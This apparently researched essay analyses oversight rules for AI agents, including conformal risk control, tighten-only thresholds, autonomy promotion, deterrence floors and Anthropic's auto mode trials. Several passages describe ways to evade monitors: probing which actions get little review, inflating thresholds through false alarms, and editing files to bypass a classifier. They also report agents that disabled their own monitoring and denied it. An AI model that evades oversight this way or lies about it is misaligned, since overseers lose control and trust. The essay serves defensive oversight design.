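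But to set the odds of such a lottery, the designer would have to know in advance how often the longest patch was harmful. CCO adjusts to that frequency automatically. In another test, Overman and Bayati raised the chance of a planted vulnerability from 20% to 80% after 100 tasks and lowered it again after another 100. With a 5% target, CCO's rates in the three phases were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. The rate for a majority vote among the overseers, with a threshold continually refitted to all the past data, reached 18.2% in the middle phase.

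The results were similar on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The agent earned about as much reward with the 15% target as without oversight, but about a quarter less with the 5% target. These rates count only violations the agent could have avoided, and they rely on the judgement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that played the game.

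### When harm is reported late, wrongly or not at all

Both experiments gave the system a loss after every action. In ordinary use, an overseer that approves a patch containing a vulnerability gets no such immediate feedback.

Delay weakens the limit but doesn't destroy it. If every loss arrives within D actions, Overman and Bayati show that the limit becomes

α + ((λ̄ - λ₀)/η + D + 1)/n.

For a coding agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a delay of up to a week means D is 7,000. The theorem allows 7,000 more harmful actions than it would without the delay. Spread over a year's actions, these add 1.9 percentage points to the limit.

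Random errors in the reported losses also do little lasting damage if they average to zero, since their effect shrinks with the square root of n. Errors that lean in one direction are worse because the integrator keeps adding them up. For errors of any pattern, Overman and Bayati prove only that the limit rises by no more than the largest possible error. If reviewers can miss a harmful action altogether, that error is 1, the whole range of the loss, and the limit rules nothing out. By a rough calculation, if reviewers notice only half of the harmful actions, the rule can hold the harm they notice at 5% while the true rate is 10%.

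There may also be too few reviewers to follow up every action. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) studies a system that can track only a fixed number of unresolved cases at once. The system chooses at random which cases to track and for how long, and gives more weight to results it was less likely to see. A result it had a one-in-four chance of seeing counts four times, to make up for the three similar results it probably missed.

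With this correction, the average loss still approaches the target, but more slowly. If n is the number of decisions, d is the longest delay, and K is the number of cases the system can track at once, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to (d/n)^(K/(K+1)), compared with d/n when the system can track everything. For a million decisions and a delay of 100 steps, ignoring constant factors, the gap is about 0.01 when tracking one case at a time, 0.0006 when tracking four, and 0.0001 when tracking everything. Limited follow-up can therefore reduce the gap substantially. But weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of follow-up, so this method does not help an overseer that never checks the actions it classes as "safe".

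### Where the rule came from and how to set its gain

The update began as a way to adjust the margin of error on forecasts. Conformal prediction gives each forecast a range that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès showed how to adjust the range after each hit or miss when the data keep changing. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) recast this procedure as a PID controller, a type widely used in engineering. Such controllers combine responses to the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's trend (derivative).

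The proportional part of Angelopoulos and colleagues' method is the same update as CCO's, with the width of the range in place of λ. The name is confusing because they also prove that this part is an integrator. Each change in width is proportional to the latest error, but the changes add up. Their separate integral part adds a correction that is gentle when the accumulated error is small and becomes very steep as that error grows.

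Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the derivative part with a second model that forecasts the coming errors. They tested the full method on predictions of Covid deaths in California. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the true count fell outside the 80% ranges of the forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control eight times, and outside the corrected ranges three times. The second model could learn from errors in other states. CCO has no forecasting model, but an overseer could use one to raise λ before a risky software release instead of waiting for harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that forecasting can make the results worse when the errors have no pattern to predict.

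The designer still has to choose the step size, and a small one can be dangerous. When Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot in a crowded scene using their method, it collided with a person at a step size of 50, the smallest they tried, but not at 100, 500 or 1,000. A robot that always used the most cautious setting hit nobody but never reached its goal.

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, explain that a controller that takes large steps may recover quickly after conditions change but then oscillate, while a slow one can leave ranges too narrow for a long time. They illustrate this with a schematic drawing, not data. In a simulation they report, 343 controllers with a 90% target all achieved between 90.1% and 90.9%, but the widths of their ranges differed. By analogy, two overseers could meet the same limit on harm while blocking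 very different amounts of useful work.

Some of the movement in the setting, λ, comes from the guarantee itself. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) points out that with a constant step size every outcome moves the setting, so it never settles even when conditions are steady. Suppose an agent at a perfectly chosen, fixed λ has a 5% chance of doing harm with each action. Over 10,000 actions it will do harm about 500 times, typically give or take about 22 by chance alone. A rule that has to stay within 16 of the target must therefore respond to luck, tightening after bad luck and relaxing after good luck.

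Gui and colleagues prove that the guarantee worsens performance by at most a constant factor if it tolerates deviations about as large as those chance produces. Stricter guarantees force the setting away from its ideal value more often. When the limits above and below the target differ, the looser one determines the loss in performance. This helps oversight, which needs only an upper limit on harm, so the lower limit can be loose enough to keep the loss small.

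They also propose a less disruptive rule, which estimates a good setting from past data and overrides it only when one more error would break the limit. For an AI agent, that would mean forcing the baseline action once the allowance for harm has run out. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a similar guard, which keeps errors within a quota even when the data change, provided the system receives immediate feedback on each error.

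## The case for restricting how scrutiny is lowered

CCO lowers scrutiny slightly after every harmless action, so an agent that acts harmlessly for long enough ends up under light oversight, whatever its reason for behaving well. A more cautious design lets scrutiny rise automatically but limits who may lower it or how far it may fall.

The usual reason for restricting decreases in scrutiny more than increases is that mistakes from too little scrutiny are harder to undo. A person can later review and release legitimate work that was blocked, but no later correction can undo a fraudulent payment that has settled or a leak of private data. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) builds an oversight system on this asymmetry. The asymmetry fits payments and data leaks well, but it doesn't hold everywhere, since blocking an urgent security fix can also do permanent damage.

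### A rule that can only tighten

Marín and Chaudhary's system, RiskGate, compares an agent's recent behaviour with its usual behaviour and blocks actions when the two differ too much. Suppose a banking agent normally spends 70% of its tool calls on checking balances, 20% on transfers and 10% on managing accounts. If transfers come to dominate its last 200 calls, the difference between the two patterns, D, rises above a threshold, τ, and the system starts blocking. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

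A component called the Autopilot adjusts this threshold and three others, and lower thresholds are stricter. If u is the list of current thresholds, the Autopilot may choose anything from the set

{u′ : u′ ≤ u} ∪ {STOP},

where the inequality applies to each threshold separately. It can leave the thresholds alone, lower some or all of them, or stop the agent and hand the case to a person. It tightens when an overall health score drops below 0.3, when the score's recent trend points to trouble soon, or when the agent has already crossed a limit. Each threshold also has a lowest permitted value. If the agent has reached a limit and the relevant threshold cannot go any lower, the Autopilot stops the agent.

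The argument for never loosening a threshold automatically concerns attackers. RiskGate measures how far the agent is from its limit as

(τ - D)/τ.

With a threshold of 0.085 and a difference of 0.08, the margin is 6%, which is a warning sign. If an attacker gets the system to raise the threshold to 0.16, the margin becomes 50%, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. An attacker might do this by provoking false alarms until an automatic rule raises the threshold to reduce them. This attack fails if no automatic rule can raise the threshold.

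Marín and Chaudhary call the tighten-only property the weakest theoretical link in their framework, because it blocks one known attack without limiting how wrong the risk estimate can be under others. For example, an attacker who understands the thresholds could keep the agent's behaviour just inside them without needing to loosen anything.

Marín and Chaudhary's main theorem about the Autopilot is also modest, and they describe it as "deliberately weak". They prove that from any permitted starting point, some sequence of allowed choices keeps the system either within its limits or stopped. The proof needs only one strategy, which is to leave the thresholds alone until the agent reaches a limit and then stop it, since stopping is always allowed. A system that shut down every agent soon after it started would therefore satisfy the theorem. They do not prove that tightening the thresholds can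 keep an agent working safely without a shutdown. That would require the thresholds to tighten faster than the agent's behaviour drifts, which they treat as an assumption. The proof also relies on the system detecting that the agent has reached a limit before the agent exceeds it, but one large transfer can exceed a limit in a single step.

Marín and Chaudhary report no empirical test. They trace two attacks through their equations with assumed numbers and leave detection rates and false alarm rates to later work.

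RiskGate also has a slower automatic way to loosen thresholds. A learning algorithm chooses among seven or eight candidate thresholds based on their past performance. Marín and Chaudhary consider this compatible with the tighten-only rule because it responds to accumulated evidence. However, the algorithm's scoring isn't especially cautious. It gives 1.5 points for blocking a real anomaly, 0.5 for allowing a normal action, -1 for missing an anomaly and -2 for a false alarm. The correct decision therefore scores 2.5 points more than the wrong one whether or not the action is anomalous, so blocking has the higher expected score only when an anomaly is more likely than not. A bank would presumably want to block a large transfer even if the probability of an anomaly were much lower.

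### Schemes in which a person promotes the agent

Many designers describe the same restriction in terms of autonomy. People check less of an agent's work at each higher level of autonomy, and only a person can approve a move up. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit approval and a written record for any increase in autonomy.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) specifies what the person should see before approving. Its agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. At first the agent only observes. It then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, later prepares work that takes effect once a person endorses it, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, promotion requires that the rate at which people have had to correct the agent's recent work is below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods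 earlier. If an automatic quality score is available, enough of the work must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. A skill is demoted automatically if corrections become too frequent or the agent meets work too unlike what it knows, and it must meet all the conditions again to be promoted.

Because the test requires improvement, a skill that needed no corrections three periods ago and needs none now fails it. A skill demoted by a false alarm can get stuck in the same way if its record was already good. A test that only limited the correction rate would avoid this.

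*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also gives each skill its own autonomy level, from drafting without acting to acting freely with later audits. For example, a sales agent might assess new customers with full autonomy but be allowed only to draft contract terms. Fixed code may lower a level after a serious failure, but only a person may raise one. To make this restriction hard to bypass, the design prevents any language model from writing to the field that stores the level, and code outside the model checks a verified copy of that field each time the agent acts.

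Enforcing the restriction outside the model matters because an agent may lower its own scrutiny without intending to escape it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. A written policy that only people may reduce monitoring does little if the agent has permission to edit the monitoring system. Files that the agent works on can also lower scrutiny. Anthropic tells users to keep auto mode's rules out of a project's settings files, because a downloaded project or a build step could otherwise add its own exceptions.

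Other designs promote agents automatically. *Soei* (2026) proposes levels for coding agents. An agent gains each level when its scores on a set of tests are good enough and loses it when they slip. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns agents that repair computer networks, requires an agent to perform well on every metric for a minimum period before promotion. If failures in one category become too frequent, the agent loses autonomy in that category, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to giving advice only.

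A manager's decision can improve on these automatic gates if the manager has information the gates don't use, for example, that last month's work was unusually easy or that the company is about to connect the agent to its payroll. If the manager sees only the correction rate, the approval adds little. Weber and Taneja point out that a low rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend planting occasional errors to find out which.

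There is no direct evidence yet that human-approved promotion works better for AI agents. Weber and Taneja's pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, measured the quality of an agent's answers and did not test the promotion rule. Larsen and Moghaddam's position paper contains no experiments.

A restriction on lowering scrutiny does not make it rise when it should. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) analyses a rule that gives an agent one of six levels of authority, based on a readiness score that combines trust, stability and risk. The rule reduces authority only when the score falls by more than a set amount in a single interval. If that amount were 0.1, an agent whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.1 by 0.05 per interval would keep its full authority. A designer can prevent this by also reducing authority whenever the score is below a fixed level.

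### What false alarms cost

The main objection to tighten-only rules is that every false alarm leaves a permanent mark. Suppose an overseer reviews 20% of an agent's actions, and each alarm raises that share by 20 percentage points until it reaches 100%. The agent never does anything dangerous, but each day there is a 1% chance of a false alarm. In a year, the expected number is

365 × 0.01 = 3.65.

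Four alarms are enough to reach full review, and the chance of at least four within the year is about 50%. The chance of none is only 2.6%. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Even if the danger does not change, the workload starts at 200 daily reviews and has about a 50% chance of reaching 1,000 by the end of the year, which would eliminate the time savings the scheme was meant to provide.

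Tightening can also lead to more tightening. In RiskGate, an agent with a difference D of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.085 has a margin of 41%. If a false alarm makes the Autopilot lower the threshold to 0.06, the margin falls to 17%. The smaller margin lowers the health score, which is one of the possible triggers for another tightening. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their trend estimate cannot separate this effect from real drift. They accept the error because it is on the cautious side, but such errors accumulate under a rule that cannot loosen the threshold.

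The standard reply is that people should review the settings on a schedule and undo increases that proved unnecessary. In the example, if someone does this every three months and always judges correctly, the share under review averages about 29%. Without these quarterly checks, it averages about 54% over the first year and keeps climbing afterward. For a single agent, four meetings a year is little work for this reduction.

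The work of investigating false alarms grows quickly when each skill has its own level, as in the schemes of Weber and Taneja and of Larsen and Moghaddam. A company with 50 skills and the same false alarm rate for each would have about 180 false alarms a year, which would take about 90 hours to investigate at half an hour each. That may still be manageable, but someone who finds a false alarm almost every time will be tempted to stop investigating and approve every request to relax scrutiny. An attacker would then only have to wait for the next scheduled review.

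Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, propose monitoring whether reviewers are still checking requests carefully. Their system records how long each reviewer takes, how often they reject a request, and whether they open the evidence. If approvals for a skill come within seconds, the evidence stays unopened and a quarter passes without a rejection, the system stops adopting new automated versions of that skill unattended. Weber and Taneja describe reliance on human authorisation as a bet that can be lost. The warning signs are imperfect, because a quarter without rejections could mean that no request deserved one. The planted errors in their other scheme would help distinguish this from careless reviewing.

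Another reply is to make false alarms rarer. If the rule tightened only after alarms on two consecutive days, and false alarms were independent from day to day, the chance of a false increase from any given pair of days would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is roughly one every 27 years. However, the overseer would respond to real danger a day later, and false alarms are often not independent. A software update that makes an agent look unusual on Monday will probably do the same on Tuesday.

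### A floor high enough to deter

The other restriction is a floor, a minimum level of scrutiny that applies regardless of the risk estimate. Applying it needs no human decision, and false alarms cannot raise it, but the designer has to choose its level. One approach is to set it high enough that the expected loss from a deliberate violation exceeds the expected gain.

Suppose an agent gains G if a harmful action gets through and loses L if the reviewer catches it. The overseer reviews a random share s of actions and the catch rate is c, so the chance of being caught is sc. The agent's expected gain from the harmful action is

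(1 - sc)G - scL.

This is zero or less when sc(G + L) is at least G. Dividing by c(G + L) gives the floor:

s ≥ G / (c(G + L)).

If G is 1 and L is 9, the overseer has to catch at least one violation in ten. This requires reviewing 11% of actions if the catch rate is 89%, but 74% if it is 13.6%. Researchers have reported catch rates this far apart, so the quality of review can matter more to the floor than any other term in the formula. If the catch rate is below 10%, even reviewing every action would not be enough.

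The floor has to apply to each type of action separately. In the earlier example of a coding agent, the overseer reviewed all 100 deletions a day and none of the 900 edits. It reviewed 10% of actions overall, but an agent that wanted to do harm through an edit faced no risk at all. Bringing edits up to an 11% floor takes about 100 more reviews a day, which doubles the workload. At the lower catch rate it takes about 660 more. The checks also have to be random, because an agent that can predict which edits the overseer will review can save its violations for the others. (Random checks have a separate benefit, since they give the overseer unbiased data on actions it would otherwise skip.)

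Deterrence works only on someone who weighs the odds of being caught, and an honest mistake involves no such decision. A coding agent that misreads an instruction and overwrites the wrong file does so just as often under an 11% floor as under none. The floor then helps only when reviewers happen to catch the mistake. At exactly the deterrence floor, G/(G + L), they catch one in ten, so a review rate that fully deters a calculating attacker would still let through 90% of honest mistakes.

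The formula also fails for agents that are indifferent to penalties. If L is zero, the agent loses nothing when caught, so the overseer can remove its incentive only by catching every violation. It is unclear what L would be for a language model, since shutting down a session penalizes the agent only if it has aims that the shutdown would frustrate. L is easier to identify for the company that deploys the agent, or for an outside attacker who could lose an account.

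Larger gains also raise the floor. If G and L are both 9, the overseer has to catch half of all violations. This requires reviewing 56% of actions at the higher catch rate, while at the lower rate even reviewing every action would not be enough.

Tighten-only rules can weaken this kind of deterrence. The lenient setting is part of L, what an agent or its operator stands to lose. Once scrutiny has reached its maximum with no prospect of coming down, that part is gone, as it would be for Harrington's firms if the strict group were permanent. A human review that actually restores leniency after good behaviour preserves the incentive.

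### Profiling that an attacker can learn

Random checks also defend against people who study the system. In *Carnival Booth* (2002), Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that an airport that searches passengers according to a profile can catch fewer terrorists than one that searches the same number at random. They were criticising the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration had introduced a few years before. CAPS compared each passenger's data with a secret profile and selected those with the highest scores for closer inspection.

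Although the profile was secret, passengers could tell whether security staff had unpacked their bags or questioned them. One Microsoft executive described this happening to him trip after trip. A terrorist group could use this without knowing what was in the profile, by sending members on ordinary flights with nothing to hide. If CAPS singled out one member, the group would try another, and once it found someone who passed repeatedly, it would send that person on the attack.

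Chakrabarti and Strauss suppose that an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of a thorough search. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, an attacker who has learned that he doesn't fit the profile has only a 2% chance.

To compare the overall results, they assume that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. Random selection then catches

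0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%.

If C is the chance that the profile picks out the attacker, the mixed system catches

0.75 × (0.02 + C) + 0.25 × (0.98 - C) = 26% + 0.5C.

Profiling and random selection give the same chance of catching an attacker when C is 6%. An attacker who is certain to evade the profile has a 26% chance of being caught, three percentage points lower than under random selection.

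No terrorist group could be certain that a member would avoid a thorough search, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated how many practice flights it would need. The real scores were confidential, so they assumed different distributions of scores and ran 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and number of flights. After four flights without a thorough search, the attacker did better against CAPS than against random selection. After six, the CAPS profile was useless. This was true even when they assumed that terrorists scored far higher than other passengers on average, because the group needed only one member with a low score.

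The result is narrower than their claim that any system of this kind is less secure than random selection. It depends on the group having several candidates, practice flights being nearly free, the profile staying the same between the last practice flight and the attack, and most attackers probing the system. If the profile would pick out half of the attackers who don't probe, the system catches 51% of them, and on average it still beats random selection as long as at least 12% of attackers don't probe. That average offers little reassurance to an airport worried about one well-organised group, which is likely to probe.

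Their equation also shows that each percentage point moved from random selection to the profile lowers the chance that a successful evader faces a thorough search by one point. A designer can limit this loss by setting a higher floor for random selection, but that leaves fewer searches for the people who look most dangerous.

Chakrabarti and Strauss found a larger gain from improving the screening that everyone receives. If ordinary screening caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, a system using random selection would catch 42.8% overall, up from 29%. For AI agents, the equivalent is a light check on every action, which an attacker would still have to pass after finding a type of command that gets little review.

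### Actions that no context can permit

Some actions remain too risky even under the highest possible floor. The overseer can forbid these with a hard denial, which applies regardless of the risk estimate, the agent's record or what the user asked for. A hard denial doesn't require an estimate of G or L, and neither false confidence nor a careless promotion can relax it.

Claude Code supports such restrictions alongside its more flexible rules. Administrators can list actions that the software blocks before they reach the classifier, and Anthropic states that neither the user's intent nor the classifier's settings can override the block. Soft denials are weaker, because a developer can add a personal exception that overrides the organisation's rule. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that require the software to ask the user also take effect before the classifier. Claude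 Code does not automatically approve certain actions even in its most permissive mode, though users of that mode can turn off the prompt for dangerous file-deletion commands.

Requiring a person's approval every time is a milder version of the same idea. Larsen and Moghaddam would require it for legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions, however much trust the agent has earned in its other work. The agent can still take these actions, but safety again depends on how often the reviewer catches bad ones, and a tired reviewer can approve a bad refund.

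Whether to forbid an action or review it every time depends on how much harm the prohibition does. Suppose a share p of requests are harmful and each does damage v, a reviewer catches a share c of them, and blocking a harmless request causes a loss of b. The average loss per request is p(1 - c)v if every request is reviewed and (1 - p)b if the action is forbidden. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the catch rate is 89%, forbidding is better once a harmful action does about 9,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the ratio falls to about 1,200. Counting the reviewer's time would favour forbidding a little more. The damage from deleting a company's only backup could easily exceed both thresholds, while the damage from deleting a temporary file would reach neither.

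A hard denial covers only the actions the software recognises, so an agent can still get round it, just as it can get round a blocked deletion. Withholding the password to the backup server is more reliable because it works whichever command the agent tries.

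## Does a stricter setting catch more harm?

Tighten-only rules, floors and automatic rules like CCO's all respond to danger with more checking. The harm that gets through is p(1 - sc), so raising the reviewed share s helps only if the product sc rises. Doubling the number of reviews therefore reduces harm if the catch rate c falls by less than half, and increases it if c falls by more. In August 2026, Anthropic published some evidence on how far c falls, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most Claude Code plans.

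### The trial of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a paid coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those auto mode's classifier made on the same commands.

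The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the totals determine the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, so adding a human veto would have helped little.

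The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of that drop may come from who was still answering, because people who click through quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than people who stop to read. Anthropic doesn't say whether it put the dangerous prompt at a random position.

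A larger gap in the trial is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side. A reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The classifier probably didn't win this way, because it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's separate test on its employees' work.

### When more prompts catch less

Suppose a session contains 200 commands, 20 of which look risky, and one command is dangerous. Suppose also that the user catches a dangerous command 17% of the time during the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that. (The real decline is probably more gradual.) If Claude Code asks only about the 20 risky commands and the dangerous one is among them, the user has a 17% chance of stopping it. If Claude Code asks about all 200, and the dangerous command is equally likely to come anywhere in the session, the chance is

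(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%.

The stricter setting halved the protection because it added 180 harmless prompts, which took attention away from the dangerous one.

The result depends on how likely the dangerous command is to be among the 20 that look risky. If that chance is 40%, asking about those 20 stops the dangerous command 6.8% of the time, while asking about all 200 stops it 8% of the time. The two settings are equally effective when the chance is 47%. If the overseer picks commands at random, more prompts never reduce protection in this model. Asking about 50 random commands stops the dangerous one 4.25% of the time, so asking about all 200 gives less than double the protection for four times the prompts. More random prompts would reduce protection only if fatigue also affected the early prompts, for example because a user who expects 200 prompts every day stops reading them altogether.

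Turan's simulation shows the same reversal. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews (its capacity), then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending everything let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when everything was sent. Anthropic's trial is a start on measuring the fatigue that Turan assumed, though its testers began at 17% and Turan's reviewer begins at 100%.

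A user who is tired of prompts can also turn them off, and a setting that requires approval for everything then gives no protection. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without being asked.

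Engineers would say that in both cases the process gain, which is the effect of scrutiny on harm, changes sign, so more scrutiny causes more harm. This gain is separate from the gain of the rule that sets scrutiny. In these cases, a rule that adds prompts after every incident would cause more incidents and add still more prompts in response.

### The fallback to manual approval

Claude Code has a rule that may already do this. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it stops relying on the classifier and asks the user to approve actions. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want. In the trial, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%, so handing decisions to a person once evidence of danger has built up may catch less harm, even though it looks like an increase in scrutiny.

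The comparison may be even less favourable for commands that set off the fallback, because the classifier has already blocked them. In the trial, the testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked.

How much this matters depends on how long the fallback lasts and what triggers it. An unofficial documentation page, *auto mode*, says that approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on. If so, the user may review only one command before the classifier resumes. The user will also have seen few prompts that session, so the early catch rate of 17% is a better estimate than 5%.

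False alarms can also trigger the fallback. At a rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, which is possible in a long unattended session. Three in a row would almost never happen if false blocks were independent, but an agent whose command is wrongly blocked often tries something similar. Handing over to a person makes sense in these cases because the classifier typically misjudges what the user agreed to, and the user can correct it.

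When Claude Code runs without a user to ask, it ends the process instead. The trial's figures suggest this is safer than asking, but it loses unfinished work whenever the blocks were mistaken. A compromise would be to let the user release a specific blocked action while the classifier kept checking everything else. A careless user could still release a dangerous command, but the classifier would catch the next one.

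### Why people may do better than the trial suggests

The testers had little to lose because they were working on someone else's code, in an environment where deleting a database would have affected other people, if anyone. A developer about to delete a week of their own work might read more carefully.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work, although it is weaker than the evidence from the trial. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. It rated the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

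These users did own their code, and manual approval still had worse results. But they chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for "sensitive work". If users follow that advice, manual sessions will involve more production databases to begin with. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode.

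A run of blocks could also make users more alert. The testers saw the dangerous command in a stream of routine prompts, whereas a prompt in auto mode is unusual and comes after something has gone wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs by habit, and that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. A rare prompt that explained why the classifier had blocked the last three actions might work much better than the prompts in the trial, but nobody seems to have tested this.

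The nearest evidence is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about all 18 blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and asked people about the other ten, including all seven oversteps. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven. Cutting routine prompts did not make people stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

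The people in Yan's study who had to approve every action still blocked a share more than four times as large as Anthropic's testers did. The two studies are hard to compare, because Yan's overreaching actions were mostly mild (one was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed). But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while Claude Code's prompts show a command, so poor information could explain part of what looks like fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even a fresh and careful reader would have no reason to reject it.

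The amount of information users see may also help explain why they reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that prompts for individual commands usually show one line of raw text, while plans and previews of file changes show the most information. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harm, since they may reject a safe plan because they would rather build the feature another way. But it does show that the same users can engage with a decision, which makes plan approval a more promising place for human review than a command prompt that follows many others.

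Weber and Taneja's warning about low correction rates applies to permission prompts too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The trial measured whether people notice one bad command among dozens, so it is compatible with this recommendation if the reviewer checks only a few important changes, knows the system and takes time over each one.

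### Why an independent test found that 81% got through

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine maintenance such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs on a shared cluster. In a typical request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where other people's jobs have very similar names. Each request has a fixed list of what the agent may touch. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected something outside the list. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 actions (81%).

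Some unsafe actions never reached the classifier because auto mode doesn't review most edits to files inside the project. The test environments kept their records of jobs and stored data in such files, and when an agent could not find the usual command for deleting an item, it often edited the record instead. Edits accounted for 51 of the 142 unsafe actions, and all 51 went through. This is the same substitution as in the earlier example, where an agent emptied a file it could not delete. Ji and colleagues saw no sign that the agent was trying to avoid review.

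The unreviewed edits explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's trial. The classifier allowed 64 (70%) of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed, compared with 11% in the trial. The main reason is probably that the two tests involved different kinds of danger. In Anthropic's trial, someone inserted clearly dangerous commands into sessions where the tester was doing unrelated work. In AmPermBench, the user did ask for a job to be cancelled, and the action is unsafe only because the job belongs to a colleague. The classifier doesn't see the output of the agent's tools, so it may be unable to tell whose job it is.

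Ji and colleagues also count every action outside the list as unsafe, however little harm it does. They tested the version available in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Because they designed the requests to be ambiguous, they warn against comparing their result with figures from ordinary use. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in practice, but it does show that an 89% catch rate for flagrant commands is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches subtle ones.

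AmPermBench also provides a rough test of strictness. Half of the requests concerned low-impact systems, and half concerned high-impact ones, such as production servers. The classifier blocked requests more readily when they concerned high-impact systems.

| Classifier's decision | Low-impact systems | High-impact systems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe actions blocked | 8 of 67 (12%) | 19 of 75 (25%) |
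| Safe actions blocked | 6 of 65 (9%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |

The stricter setting caught more harm here, but the share of safe actions blocked rose faster than the share of unsafe actions blocked. The numbers are small, so the increase in the catch rate could be partly chance. The extra false blocks would also bring a session closer to the fallback, so if a classifier becomes stricter on production systems, a tired user could end up making more of the decisions there.

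No one has reported how well people do on AmPermBench. They might do better than the classifier, because a user who asks the agent to cancel "my" job probably knows which job is theirs.

### Raising scrutiny with better information

An overseer can also become stricter by looking at better evidence, without asking more often. Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research's attacks, and they cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) reports that the pilot also used existing benchmarks and tests in which the attack adapts during the session. It gives no miss rates, so those come from Anthropic, and no human reviewers faced the same attacks. Apollo Research also warns that giving a monitor more to read makes it slower, more expensive and easier for an attacker to manipulate.

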